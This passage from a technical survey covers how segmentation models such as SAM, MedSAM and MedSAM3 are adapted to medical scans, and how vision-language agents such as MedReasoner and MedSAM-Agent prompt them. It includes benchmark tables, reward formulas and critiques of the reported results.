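The categories also obscure the agent's over-trust in tools. If SAM 3 misses two clearly visible mugs and the agent repeats its count, the failure is classified as a wrong tool output, even though the agent had the image and could have caught the error. Better detectors would fix such cases, and a VLM that checks the count against the image might too.

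Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject good evidence. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Google's Gemini Flash models tools for drawing lines, cropping and sampling colours, then tested them on optical illusions. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look curved against a background of spokes, but some test images contained lines that really were curved. On these, the model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, and the annotated picture showed the other line curving away from it, but the model often still answered that the line was straight.

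Wang and Wang suggest that the models have learned from thousands of genuine illusions that lines in such pictures are always straight. They describe these failures from transcripts and give no rates, so it isn't clear how common the failures are. Another of their examples is debatable. The model was given two colour readings that differed by one step out of 255 and called the colours effectively the same, which Wang and Wang count as an error. But they also found that image compression can create such differences between identical colours, so ignoring a single step may be sensible.

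In the Hering case, the evidence was a picture that the model had to interpret, whereas the false "not detected" message gave a conclusion in words. A VLM may therefore give too much weight to a tool's text and too little to a tool's image, but the two experiments used different models and neither tested this directly.

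## Adapting segmentation models to medical images, from MedSAM to MedSAM3

SAM, SAM 3 and Grounding DINO learned mainly from photographs, and nearly every system described so far uses them on photographs. On medical scans, they often outline the wrong region or return nothing, so a reasoning model that relies on them starts with bad evidence. Since 2023, researchers have retrained such models on medical images. These versions differ in which weights changed and in how a user specifies what to outline.

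### How scans differ from photographs

A pixel in a CT scan measures how strongly a point in the body absorbs X-rays, whereas the brightness of a pixel in a photograph depends on the lighting. CT values are in Hounsfield units, with water at 0 and air at about −1,000. They can range from −2,000 to 2,000, but SAM takes ordinary images with 256 levels of brightness, so the CT values must be converted first.

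This conversion can hide a tumour. Suppose a liver measures 100 units and a tumour inside it measures 60. Spreading all 4,000 units over 256 levels separates them by only about 2.5 levels. To train MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, Ma, He and colleagues kept only a window of values suited to each tissue (*Segment Anything in Medical Images*, 2023). Their soft-tissue window runs from −160 to 240, so the same difference becomes 40 / 400 × 255 = 25.5 levels. In their lung window, which is 1,500 units wide, it would be about 7 levels, so the right preparation depends on what the user wants to find.

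Even in a good window, a tumour can fade into healthy tissue, without the sharp edge of a mug on a desk. Some lesions cover only a few pixels. CT and MRI scans are also three-dimensional, made up of many parallel slices. SAM processes each slice separately, so it can't use the neighbouring slices to locate a faint edge.

### What unadapted models miss

SAM's accuracy varies widely between medical datasets. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), an early evaluation, its average IoU ranged from 0.11 on spine MRI scans to 0.87 on hip X-rays, according to *LuGSAM*. The evaluation also found that SAM worked best with box prompts.

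*SAM-Med2D* (2023) compares SAM with an adapted version on ten types of image. The table gives Dice scores, as percentages, after a single click on the target.

| Type of image | SAM | SAM-Med2D |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 15.8 | 74.8 |
| MRI | 16.5 | 57.2 |
| Fundus (photographs of the retina) | 23.0 | 76.9 |
| X-ray | 23.1 | 64.3 |
| PET | 34.5 | 78.6 |
| CT | 48.4 | 77.3 |
| Dermoscopy (magnified skin) | 55.3 | 87.7 |
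| Endoscopy | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Microscopy | 79.0 | 60.8 |
| Histopathology (stained tissue) | 80.0 | 76.9 |

SAM beat the adapted model, SAM-Med2D, on microscopy and histopathology. These are colour images, closer to photographs than MRI scans are, and SAM received them at 1,024 pixels across, compared with 256 for SAM-Med2D. The type of image isn't the whole explanation, because *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a review, describes other tests from 2023 in which SAM did worse on histopathology than on chest X-rays.

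A single click is also a hard test because it can refer to an organ or to a lesion inside it. Over the whole test set, SAM's Dice score rose from 36.9 with a click to 74.5 with a box. SAM-Med2D scored 70.0 with a click and 79.3 with a box, so adaptation helped far less when the prompt was more precise.

SAM 3 can take a phrase instead, but then it also has to recognise the medical term. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MedSAM3* before retraining the model. The specialists in the table are networks such as U-Net, a standard design for medical segmentation, each trained on the dataset it is scored on. The scores are Dice coefficients, which range from 0 to 1, and the box prompts come from the true masks.

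| Target | Type of image | SAM 3, phrase only | SAM 3, phrase and box | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung infection | Chest X-ray | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Breast tumour | Ultrasound | 0 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Skin lesion | Dermoscopy | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Polyp | Endoscopy | 0 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Retinal arteries and veins | Infrared | 0 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Cell nuclei | Histopathology | 0 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
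| Liver and liver tumour | CT | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.79 |
| Prostate | MRI | 0.61 | Not tested | 0.90 |
| Stroke lesion | MRI | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.77 |

Comparing the two SAM 3 columns helps separate problems with the text prompt from problems with the images. Endoscopy produces ordinary colour pictures, and SAM 3 outlined polyps fairly well when given a box, so the zero for "polyp" is mostly a failure to connect the word to the picture. The same is true of cell nuclei, where the prompt "nuclei" scored zero but "cell" scored 0.68 on the same images. SAM 3 would score exactly zero if it predicted that the concept was absent and returned no mask. In other cases it returned the wrong mask, often outlining the lungs in CT scans when prompted for the liver.

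A bounding box didn't solve the problem for retinal vessels, however. A box around the arteries also contains the veins, and the thin, branching vessels fill little of it.

Grounding DINO also handles medical terms poorly. *BiomedParse* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it could detect requests for things that an image doesn't contain, such as brain tissue in a chest X-ray. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random valid request above a random invalid one. Grounding DINO scored 0.61, where random guessing scores 0.50, and the paper's own model, also called BiomedParse, scored 0.99. BiomedParse had been trained on medical images and Grounding DINO had not, so the comparison doesn't show how much retraining would help Grounding DINO.

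### Retraining most of SAM: MedSAM

MedSAM has the same design as SAM. Ma and colleagues started from SAM's weights and trained on 1.57 million pairs of images and masks, covering ten types of image and more than 30 types of cancer. They updated all 90 million weights in the image encoder and all 4 million in the mask decoder. They left the prompt encoder unchanged because it could already represent a box. (*SAM-Med2D* describes MedSAM as retraining only the decoder, on about 1.1 million masks, which fits an earlier version.)

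The user prompts MedSAM with a box. In training, the boxes were drawn around expert masks and then shifted at random by up to 20 pixels to imitate a person's imprecision. Accuracy improved as the training set grew from 10,000 images to 100,000 and then to the full collection, including on datasets that MedSAM had not trained on.

Ma and colleagues compared MedSAM with U-Nets that each specialised in one type of image. They gave the U-Nets the same boxes as an extra input, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons in the field. MedSAM ranked first on most of 86 tasks from its training datasets and on most of 60 tasks with new datasets or new targets. The U-Nets lost much of their advantage on the new tasks. For the right kidney in one kind of MRI scan, even unadapted SAM scored 90.1%, compared with 85.3% for the U-Net.

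Ma and colleagues also trained four U-Nets for single tasks, such as outlining liver cancer in CT scans. These models often did very well on images from their own datasets but much worse on images from elsewhere, while MedSAM's accuracy stayed steady.

MedSAM also saved experts time. Two radiologists outlined adrenal tumours, which MedSAM had not been trained on, in ten CT scans. Correcting MedSAM's masks took them about 82% less time than outlining every slice by hand, even including the time spent marking the tumour's length and width every few slices.

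### Training fewer weights

Updating 94 million weights takes a lot of memory and data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes a layer's original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, it contains 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 1,024 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,024, so training changes only 8,192 + 8,192 = 16,384 weights, or 1.6% as many. BA has the same dimensions as W₀, but it can change the layer's output along only eight directions. This limits both how far the model can overfit a small dataset and how much it can learn. Adding BA to W₀ once after training lets the adapted layer run as fast as the original.

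SAMed applies LoRA to SAM's image encoder. *SAM-Med2D* lists its training set as only 3,779 masks, compared with MedSAM's 1.57 million.

SAM-Med2D instead puts adapters, like those in SAM3-I, into every block of SAM's frozen image encoder. Each adapter first averages each feature channel over the image and uses the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. It then shrinks the feature map, enlarges it again and adds the result to the original features. SAM-Med2D also retrains SAM's prompt encoder and mask decoder. Its dataset has 4.6 million images and 19.7 million masks, and about 15.8 million of the masks were used for training. The model accepts points, boxes and rough masks as prompts, and its training simulates a user who adds clicks where the previous mask was wrong.

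Because the adapters are separate from SAM's own weights, the researchers were able to remove them and retest the model on nine datasets it had not been trained on. The table gives Dice scores. The plain averages, calculated here from the nine published scores, count each dataset equally, while the weighted averages mostly reflect one large dataset of abdominal CT scans.

| Prompt and average | SAM | SAM-Med2D | SAM-Med2D without adapters |
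|---|---|---|---|
| Box, weighted | 85.4 | 81.9 | 90.1 |
| Box, plain | 74.6 | 67.1 | 80.9 |
| One point, weighted | 48.1 | 60.3 | 83.4 |
| One point, plain | 20.5 | 42.5 | 62.6 |

When prompted with boxes, the full SAM-Med2D did worse than unadapted SAM on all nine datasets, but removing its adapters made it better than SAM on all nine. This removal restores SAM's original image encoder but keeps the retrained prompt encoder and decoder. So the decoder's training transferred to new data, but the adapters made segmentation worse. This is surprising because the decoder was trained on features that the adapters had modified.

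*SAMRI-3D* (2026) also supports freezing the encoder. It found that SAM 2 performs similarly poorly on MRI scans at every model size, which suggests that a better encoder wouldn't help much. It got good results by training only the decoder and memory. However, MedSAM retrained its encoder and still did well on new datasets, so the harm from changing the encoder may be specific to SAM-Med2D's adapters or its smaller images.

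Starting from a medical model can also reduce the data needed for a new task. *MedSAM-CA* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added a small network for fine edges to MedSAM and trained 7 million weights in total. With 2% of the melanoma training images, the model reached a Dice score of 94.4%, compared with about 97% using all of them. But skin lesions are among the easier targets, so a faint tumour might need more examples.

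### From single slices to whole scans: MedSAM2

SAM 2 can track an object through a video, and researchers apply it to scans by treating the slices as frames. *Segment anything model 2* (Mazurowski, 2024) tested SAM 2 on 21 datasets without training it on medical images. On individual slices, it performed about as well as SAM. When it propagated a mask from slice to slice, its accuracy depended on which slices had prompts and on the direction of tracking.

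*MedSAM2* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) retrained all the weights of the smallest SAM 2.1 model on 455,000 pairs of 3D images and masks and 76,000 video frames. The user draws a box on the middle slice of the target, where a lesion is usually widest. MedSAM2 outlines the target there, then tracks it towards both ends of the scan. A memory of eight slices helps it follow an edge that is faint on the current slice.

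The table compares MedSAM2 with EfficientMedSAM-Top1, the winner of a 2024 competition for medical segmentation from boxes, by median Dice score.

| Target | EfficientMedSAM-Top1 | MedSAM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT | 83.6 | 88.8 |
| Lesions in CT | 78.0 | 86.7 |
| Lesions in MRI | 82.3 | 88.4 |

Some results were far below the median. With MedSAM2, a quarter of the CT lesions scored below 74.3. Adaptation made little difference for easy targets. Unadapted SAM 2.1 often scored above 95% on kidneys and lungs, and did as well as MedSAM2 on the easier set of polyp videos.

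Ma and colleagues used MedSAM2 to annotate 5,000 lesions in CT scans, retraining it on the corrected masks after each of the first two rounds. The average time per lesion fell from 526 seconds by hand to 289, 185 and 74 seconds in the three rounds. They report that MedSAM2 can reduce manual annotation time by more than 85%, but that figure applies only to the final round. Over all three rounds, the saving is about 75% for CT lesions, 79% for liver lesions in MRI and 78% for heart ultrasound. The manual times are rough because they come from one radiologist annotating five cases of each type of lesion and ten ultrasound frames.

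Tracking is sometimes less accurate than prompting each slice. For the liver lesions, Ma and colleagues had boxes for every slice as well as for the whole lesion. Outlining each slice from its own box was more accurate than tracking from the middle slice, so they used the slice-by-slice masks as the starting point for corrections. MedSAM2 may also lose thin, curving structures such as vessels, and polyps that leave the camera's view for longer than the model's memory lasts.

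### Text from a fixed list: BiomedParse

MedSAM and MedSAM2 must be given a box and can't act on the word "tumour", whereas BiomedParse accepts a phrase. Zhao and colleagues built its training data from 45 segmentation datasets whose labels were worded inconsistently. They used GPT-4 to match these labels to 82 standard object types, including organs, abnormalities and kinds of cell, and to supply synonyms. This produced 3.4 million image-mask-label triples, from which BiomedParse learned what each type of object usually looks like.

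A phrase saves the most work when an image contains many similar objects. On 42 images of colon tissue, one phrase describing the glands gave BiomedParse a median Dice score of 0.94. MedSAM scored no higher than 0.75 without tight boxes, and needed 430 of them for comparable results. BiomedParse also beat MedSAM on a larger test set of 102,855 examples, even when MedSAM was given boxes from the true masks. Its lead was greater when Grounding DINO supplied the boxes, especially on CT and tissue images.

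Part of BiomedParse's lead comes from irregular objects, where its advantage was largest. A box describes a round lesion well but gives little information about the shape of an irregular one.

The synonyms allow some freedom of wording, but BiomedParse was not trained on any type of object outside its 82. MedSAM doesn't recognise names at all, but it can try to segment anything that fits in a box, as it did with the adrenal tumours.

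### MedSAM3: open vocabulary in principle

MedSAM3, from November 2025, aims to remove both limitations by retraining SAM 3, which accepts any short phrase. Liu and colleagues froze SAM 3's image and text encoders and trained the rest of its detector. They paired each image with a phrase of at most three words, taken from the dataset's documentation to avoid vague or inconsistent terms.

MedSAM3 has one version trained with phrases alone and another trained with phrases plus boxes from the true masks. The evaluation uses four datasets of 2D images, each with its own phrase: "breast tumor", "optic cup" (a hollow in the optic nerve that enlarges in glaucoma), "skin lesion" and "polyp".

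| Model and prompt | Breast tumour | Optic cup | Skin lesion | Polyp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, phrase | 0 | 0 | 0.219 | 0 |
| MedSAM3, phrase | 0.267 | 0.083 | 0.569 | 0.144 |
| SAM 3, phrase and box | 0.711 | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.767 |
| MedSAM3, phrase and box | 0.777 | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.883 |
| MedSAM, box | 0.751 | 0.848 | 0.918 | 0.766 |
| U-Net, no prompt | 0.762 | 0.848 | 0.876 | 0.824 |

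Training improved every score when the prompt was only a phrase, but the results are still far too poor to use. A U-Net that takes no prompt did much better, because it had learned to find the one target in its dataset. The frozen encoders may be part of the problem. If SAM 3's text encoder represents "optic cup" badly, the detector has to learn what the phrase refers to from the training images alone.

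With boxes, training raised SAM 3's scores by 7 to 12 points. In Liu and colleagues' own figures, this version had the best results on only two of the four datasets, although they write that it did on all four. MedSAM did better on skin lesions, and UNet 3+, a variant of U-Net, was negligibly ahead on breast tumours, with a score of 0.778.

Liu and colleagues criticise BiomedParse for its fixed vocabulary. MedSAM3 accepts phrases it wasn't trained on, but they tested the retrained model only on the four phrases above, so there's no evidence yet that it works on new ones. BiomedParse's vocabulary is about 20 times as large as that set of four. *Medical SAM3* (2026), a separate model, is broader, with text prompts for 263,705 masks from 33 datasets.

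Liu and colleagues also built an agent that works like SAM 3 Agent, with Gemini 3 Pro directing MedSAM3 for three rounds. On breast tumours, this raised the Dice score from 0.777 to 0.806. The test set probably has about 156 images, a fifth of the dataset, so about five images going from a complete miss to a perfect mask would produce the same gain. They tested the agent only on this dataset. They also don't say whether it received the true boxes, which matters a lot because MedSAM3 scored only 0.267 on these images without them.

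They think an agent helps less when the segmenter connects a term to the wrong region, similar to how SAM 3 Agent struggled with motorcycle parts.

### How much the true box gives away

A box from the true mask tells the segmenter where the target is, how large it is and that it exists at all. Suppose a lesion is an ellipse that exactly fits its box. The ellipse covers π/4, or 78.5%, of the box. A program that simply fills in the whole box, without using the image, would get a Dice score of

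2 × 0.785 / (0.785 + 1) = 0.88.

Real lesions are less regular, so filling in their boxes would usually score lower. Still, a Dice score of 0.88 from a true box is much less impressive than the same score from a network that had to find the lesion. In the MedSAM3 comparison, the U-Nets had no boxes, so their scores and MedSAM3's measure performance on different tasks.

True boxes are also tighter than those a hurried person or a detector would draw. *SAM on Medical Images* (2023) found that box size significantly affects SAM's accuracy. In 3D scans, an error on one slice can also spread to others. *SAMRI-3D* shows a thin piece of cartilage whose box covers a large area. The model outlines too much on that slice, then carries the error through the rest of the scan.

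Training on imperfect prompts is one remedy. For *SAM2-Aug*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) adapted SAM 2 to outline tumours during a course of radiotherapy. They randomly enlarged or shrank the box prompts by up to five pixels and supplied the patient's earlier scan with its tumour mask, which they also altered at random. After training on scans from only 31 liver patients, the model reached a Dice score of 0.86 on liver tumours, and 0.89 and 0.90 on separate sets of abdominal and brain tumours. Most first scans have no earlier mask, so these scores apply to follow-up treatment.

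A detector can also supply the box. *Slice-based YOLO-SAM hybrid prompting framework for automatic medical image segmentation* uses YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) adds a small network to predict the box. This removes the manual step, but as in Grounded SAM, anything the detector misses is also missing from the masks.

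### Testing on unfamiliar scans

Images from another hospital may differ in scanner, settings and patient mix. The table shows how far each evaluation goes beyond the training data.

| Model | Test images | Specialist networks in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | New images from its training datasets, plus 60 tasks with new datasets or targets | Yes, with the same boxes |
| SAM-Med2D | New images from its training datasets, plus nine new datasets | No |
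| MedSAM2 | Held-out datasets from different groups of patients | No |
| BiomedParse | Held-out images, plus tissue slides from a US health system | Not in its main comparison, with MedSAM and SAM |
| MedSAM3 | Test images from its four training datasets | Yes, without boxes |

SAM-Med2D split its main collection at random by image, so neighbouring slices from one patient's scan could appear in both the training and test sets. MedSAM kept all slices from a scan on the same side of the split. On its own test set, SAM-Med2D beat full-resolution SAM by 4.8 points with box prompts, but on the nine new datasets it scored 3.4 points below SAM until its adapters were removed. SAM-Med2D also excluded targets smaller than 100 pixels in a 256-by-256 image, so its scores don't measure performance on the smallest lesions.

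New datasets are a better test, but their scans may still come from hospitals represented in the training data, since public collections sometimes reuse each other's scans. None of these evaluations reports accuracy separately for scanners that were absent from training.

*Boundary-Aware Test-Time Adaptation for Zero-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) found, on four datasets, that fully trained specialist networks generally beat unadapted SAM but lost to versions of SAM with medical training. However, SAM and its medical versions have the advantage of a prompt. A hospital that needs one organ outlined on its own scanner, and has enough annotated examples, may still do best with a U-Net, which needs no box. The case for MedSAM is stronger when the scans or targets are unfamiliar and somebody is available to draw the box.

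## Language models that direct medical segmenters, in MedReasoner and MedSAM-Agent

MedSAM needs a box and BiomedParse needs the name of the target, but a clinical question may supply neither. For a question like "what could explain the shadow on the left?", a reasoning model has to identify the target before any segmenter can outline it. Some researchers train a VLM to do this and to prompt a separate medical segmenter. Others combine the two in one model, as in LISA.

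### MedReasoner: from a vague question to a box

*MedReasoner* (Yan, Diao and colleagues, 2025) kept Seg-Zero's arrangement but used medical models. Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM built on Qwen2.5-VL, outputs a box and two points as prompts for a frozen MedSAM2.

The reward had to change. Lingshu's boxes had an average IoU of about 0.08 before training, so most would fail Seg-Zero's threshold of 0.5 equally and teach it little. MedReasoner instead gives partial credit:

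box reward = log(3 · IoU + 1) / log 4.

Raising the IoU from 0.1 to 0.3 raises this reward from 0.19 to 0.46, while Seg-Zero's test gives zero at both values. For the points, MedReasoner draws a circle whose diameter joins the two points, draws another from the true points, and scores the circles' Dice overlap on the same curve. It then deducts up to 30% for implausible answers, such as a box far larger than the target. Two further rewards depend on the format.

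Yan and colleagues also built a dataset, U-MRG-14K, from about 14,000 existing pairs of images and masks. It covers ten types of image and 108 kinds of target. GPT-4o, given the mask and the target's name, wrote the questions and reasoning under instructions to hint at the target without naming it. Five graduate students checked the results, and two radiologists audited a tenth of them. The questions imitate vague clinical queries but were not collected from a clinic.

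The table gives average box IoU and mask Dice on about 2,500 held-out questions, as percentages. MedSAM2 produced every mask.

| Model | Trained on U-MRG-14K | Box IoU | Mask Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Lingshu-7B | No | 8.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 12.6 | 22.7 |
| Seg-Zero-7B | No | 16.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No | 18.3 | 29.7 |
| Lingshu-7B, supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 9.2 | 15.2 |
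| Lingshu-7B, Seg-Zero-style reward | Yes | 15.9 | 28.8 |
| MedReasoner-7B | Yes | 32.4 | 37.8 |

MedReasoner outperforms the general and medical VLMs partly because none of them had been trained on these questions. The last three rows are a fairer comparison, and the graded reward does much better there. Lingshu's medical training doesn't seem to have helped it draw boxes, since the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better.

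Adding reward terms for the position, shape and angle of the prompts lowered Dice to 33.5. Telling the trained model to answer without written reasoning lowered box IoU from 32.4 to 30.3 and led it to refuse 12 questions.

The graded reward helps much less on unfamiliar targets. When Yan and colleagues trained on 6,000 images from the five most common categories and tested on other categories, box IoU was 17.7 with the graded reward, 16.1 with the Seg-Zero-style reward, and 6.3 with supervised fine-tuning. Even with full training, MedReasoner's box IoU depended on the target, at 50.8 for lungs and 11.7 for tissue slides.

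### MedSAM-Agent: correcting the mask

MedReasoner prompts its segmenter only once, so it can't repair a bad outline. *MedSAM-Agent* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3-VL-8B up to five turns. In each turn, the VLM can draw a box, add a click or stop. Positive clicks mark regions to include, and negative clicks mark regions to exclude. The VLM then sees the new mask as a green overlay on the scan. The request has to name the target, so MedSAM-Agent doesn't attempt the clinical inference that MedReasoner does. Liu and colleagues also removed the VLM's written reasoning to save time and keep it focused on the image.

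The VLM first learns by imitating a program that has access to the true mask. The program starts with a box or a central click, then compares the resulting mask with the true one. If the mask misses 900 pixels of a kidney and wrongly covers 400 pixels of its surroundings, the program places a positive click deep inside the missed area. It keeps a click only if IoU rises by more than 0.04. After discarding runs with poor final masks, Liu and colleagues had 449,000 examples.

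Reinforcement learning on 9,000 harder examples follows. The reward is

0.2 · format + 0.8 · (quality + 0.1 · gains − overshoot − 0.01 · turns),

with the bracket limited to between 0 and 1. Quality is the average of the final IoU and Dice, gains are the total of all rises in IoU, and overshoot is the drop from the best IoU to the final one. Suppose three prompts produce IoUs of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70. The bracket comes to 0.762 + 0.015 − 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.70. Stopping after the second prompt would have given 0.804 + 0.015 − 0.02 = 0.80, so the VLM learns to stop while the mask is good.

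With MedSAM2 as the segmenter, average Dice over six image types was 0.263 before training, 0.769 after imitation, and 0.794 after imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.678. Imitation worked better with a mix of box and click starting prompts. It scored 0.745 when trained only on runs that started from boxes and 0.719 when trained only on runs that started from clicks. The trained agent used about two turns per image.

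### Does the agent beat the best single prompt?

Liu and colleagues write that their agent exceeds the "theoretical upper bound" of single-turn prompting, by which they mean the score a segmenter gets from one box drawn around the true mask. Such a box is a strong prompt, but its score isn't a theoretical maximum, because a click can exclude something that lies inside the box.

The claim is based on graphs for two datasets, one of ultrasound and one of chest X-rays, with the medical segmenter IMISNet. The full Dice results look different.

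| Type of image | IMISNet, true box | IMISNet, agent | MedSAM2, true box | MedSAM2, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.805 | 0.732 | 0.847 | 0.720 |
| MRI | 0.849 | 0.783 | 0.854 | 0.793 |
| X-ray | 0.706 | 0.798 | 0.897 | 0.833 |
| Ultrasound | 0.569 | 0.658 | 0.890 | 0.793 |
| Fundus | 0.841 | 0.803 | 0.846 | 0.813 |
| Endoscopy | 0.905 | 0.803 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
| Average | 0.779 | 0.763 | 0.876 | 0.794 |

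The agent beats the true box only on X-rays and ultrasound, and only with IMISNet, which handles boxes badly on those images. On X-rays of viral pneumonia, IMISNet scored 0.465 from the true box, while MedSAM2 scored 0.903 from the same box. The agent raised IMISNet's score to 0.843. Several well-placed prompts can therefore greatly improve a weak segmenter's results, which is useful, but the general claim is wrong. Falling short of a true box is not a serious failing, since the agent has to find the target itself.

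### Ophiuchus: choosing a tool and changing course

MedSAM-Agent can adjust its prompts but can't switch to another segmenter when one fails. *Ophiuchus* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose among SAM 2, BiomedParse and a zoom function. The VLM can use BiomedParse when it can name the target but can't locate it well enough to draw a box for SAM 2.

To teach the VLM to reject a poor output, Jiang and colleagues found questions that it got wrong early in training but later got right with a different sequence of tools. They combined each pair of attempts into one example in which the VLM switches from the failed sequence to the successful one. Training on these examples before reinforcement learning raised Dice from 63.9 to 67.5 on scans from three medical centres.

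The next table shows how the number and type of tools affected results. The middle column gives average accuracy over four sets of medical questions, and the last column gives Dice on the scans from the three centres.

| Tools | Questions | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 57.6 | Not tested |
| SAM 2 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| BiomedParse | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| SAM 2 and BiomedParse | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| Zoom and SAM 2 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
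| Zoom and BiomedParse | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| All three | 68.2 | 67.5 |

Adding a second segmenter improved segmentation by about 2.5 points, and adding zooming improved it by about half a point. For questions, zooming helped more. These results support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that complementary tools matter more than the number of tools. When used as the only tool, MedSAM, which Ophiuchus had not trained with, worked nearly as well as SAM 2.

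It's less clear how much the tools help overall. Ophiuchus averaged 68.0% on seven outside benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 54.9% when that model received crops of the true region. But the original model had none of Ophiuchus's training, and there is no version trained on the same questions without tools. In REVPT, nearly all of the apparent benefit disappeared when the tool-using model was compared with a model of the same size trained on the same questions without tools.

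Jiang and colleagues report that Ophiuchus used tools and answered correctly on 90.8% of the MedXpertQA questions that the original model failed, but that figure can't be right as described. The original model failed 76.5% of the benchmark, so Ophiuchus would have scored at least 69%, but it scored 39.3%. The 90.8% may be the share of those questions on which Ophiuchus called a tool, whether or not its answer was right.

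### Training the reasoner and segmenter together

Unified medical models use LISA's hidden-vector link, so gradients from the mask can reach the VLM. In *SAM Meets VLM*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL and SAM 2 this way. They argue that segmentation and language require conflicting changes to the shared weights, and they divided training into stages to reduce the conflict.

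They first adapt the vision encoder to medical images with captions. Next they train on segmentation instructions until the hidden vectors for different targets separate, which they measure with the Davies–Bouldin index:

DBI = average over targets i of maxⱼ (σᵢ + σⱼ) / d(cᵢ, cⱼ).

Here σ is the spread of a target's vectors and d is the distance between the centres of two groups. If the vectors for liver and kidney each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 1 apart, the ratio is 2. If the centres are 2 apart, the ratio is 1. Once the index falls below 1.9, Cao and colleagues start training on language and segmentation together, but they multiply the segmentation gradient entering the language model by 0.01. Finally, they freeze the VLM and train only SAM 2.

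| Segmentation gradient kept | Image questions | Text questions | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56.2 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| 30% | 56.9 | 54.9 | 62.4 |
| 1% | 57.9 | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| 0.1% | 58.8 | 56.1 | 50.4 |

Keeping 1% of the gradient raised scores on questions by less than two points but lowered scores on masks by more than eight. The last training stage recovers mask quality, raising the larger version's average Dice from 76.2 to 81.4. This unified model therefore does best when training keeps its parts mostly separate, so that little segmentation error reaches the language model, and none does in the last stage.

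In *MedPixel*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use mask errors more directly. After ordinary joint training, they sample eight replies to each indirect request and decode a mask from each reply. They then freeze the segmenter and train the VLM to prefer a reply with a clearly better mask over one with a worse mask. For the 7B version, Dice on indirect requests rose from 62.9 to 66.7.

A language model also judged whether each written explanation named the right target. It found that 57.4% did before the preference training and 55.6% did after it, a difference small enough to be chance. So training on mask errors improved the masks without improving the medical inference.

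### Separate and unified models on the same images

MedReasoner and MedPixel are almost tied on U-MRG-14K, with Dice scores of 37.8 and 37.9. MedPixel had not trained on the benchmark's questions, which counts in its favour. But its training data and the benchmark both draw on BiomedParse's collection, so it may have seen some of the test images. In the MedSAM-Agent comparison, the unified model UniBiomed scored 0.776, between the agent with MedSAM2 (0.794) and the agent with IMISNet (0.763).

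Cao and colleagues report a much larger gap on skin images, where their 8B model scores 92.1 Dice and a chain of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SAM 2 scores 33.0. The chain had no medical training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of joining the parts. SAM Meets VLM has no score on U-MRG-14K.

The argument for keeping the language model and segmenter separate is that people can inspect and replace each one. The segmenter can be replaced, but some replacements reduce accuracy much more than others. Replacing MedSAM2 with SAM-Med2D lowered MedReasoner's Dice only from 37.8 to 36.5. With MedSAM, Dice was 28.4 when the segmenter received only the box and 19.0 when it also received points, which it had not been trained to use. MedSAM-Agent's score fell by less than two points on two datasets when it was tested with a segmenter it had not trained with.

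The argument for joint training is that errors in the mask can be used to correct the reasoner. MedPixel's results support this only for the mask itself, and systems with a separate segmenter can get the same benefit. MedSAM-Agent's reward includes mask quality, even though its segmenter is frozen and passes back no gradient.

MedPixel does tolerate inaccurate boxes better. When Yang and colleagues made the true boxes 25% wider and taller, MedSAM2's Dice fell from 80.9 to 74.5, while MedPixel-7B's rose from 71.7 to 72.3. When they doubled the width and height, MedSAM2 scored 54.0 and MedPixel 75.3. MedPixel also receives a text instruction, which sometimes names the target, so it has more information than the box alone.

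### A breathless patient's X-ray

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and asks, "what could be making this patient breathless?" The patient has pneumonia, visible as a pale patch low in the left lung. A system like MedReasoner should infer that the patch is the target, draw a box around it and pass the box to MedSAM2. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
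|---|---|---|
| Infer the target | Pale patch in the left lung | Chooses the heart |
| Find the side | Right half of the picture, since the patient faces the viewer | Searches the left half |
| Draw the box | (600, 500, 800, 740) | (575, 470, 825, 770) |
| Outline the patch | 30,000 pixels | 36,000 pixels, of which 27,000 are correct |

The wrong box in the third row is 25% too wide and too tall, so its IoU is 48,000 / 75,000 = 0.64. MedSAM2 then includes part of the heart's edge in the mask, and the mask's Dice is 54,000 / 66,000 = 0.82. MedSAM-Agent could correct the mask with a negative click on the heart. If the click removed 6,000 wrong pixels, Dice would rise to 54,000 / 60,000 = 0.90.

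Getting the side wrong is worse, because the segmenter may neatly outline healthy lung. Yan and colleagues give a similar example with GPT-4o. Asked about a structure on the left of a chest X-ray, it correctly wrote that the left lung appears on the right of the picture, then drew a box that doesn't overlap MedReasoner's accurate one. A reader can catch this error by comparing the reasoning with the box.

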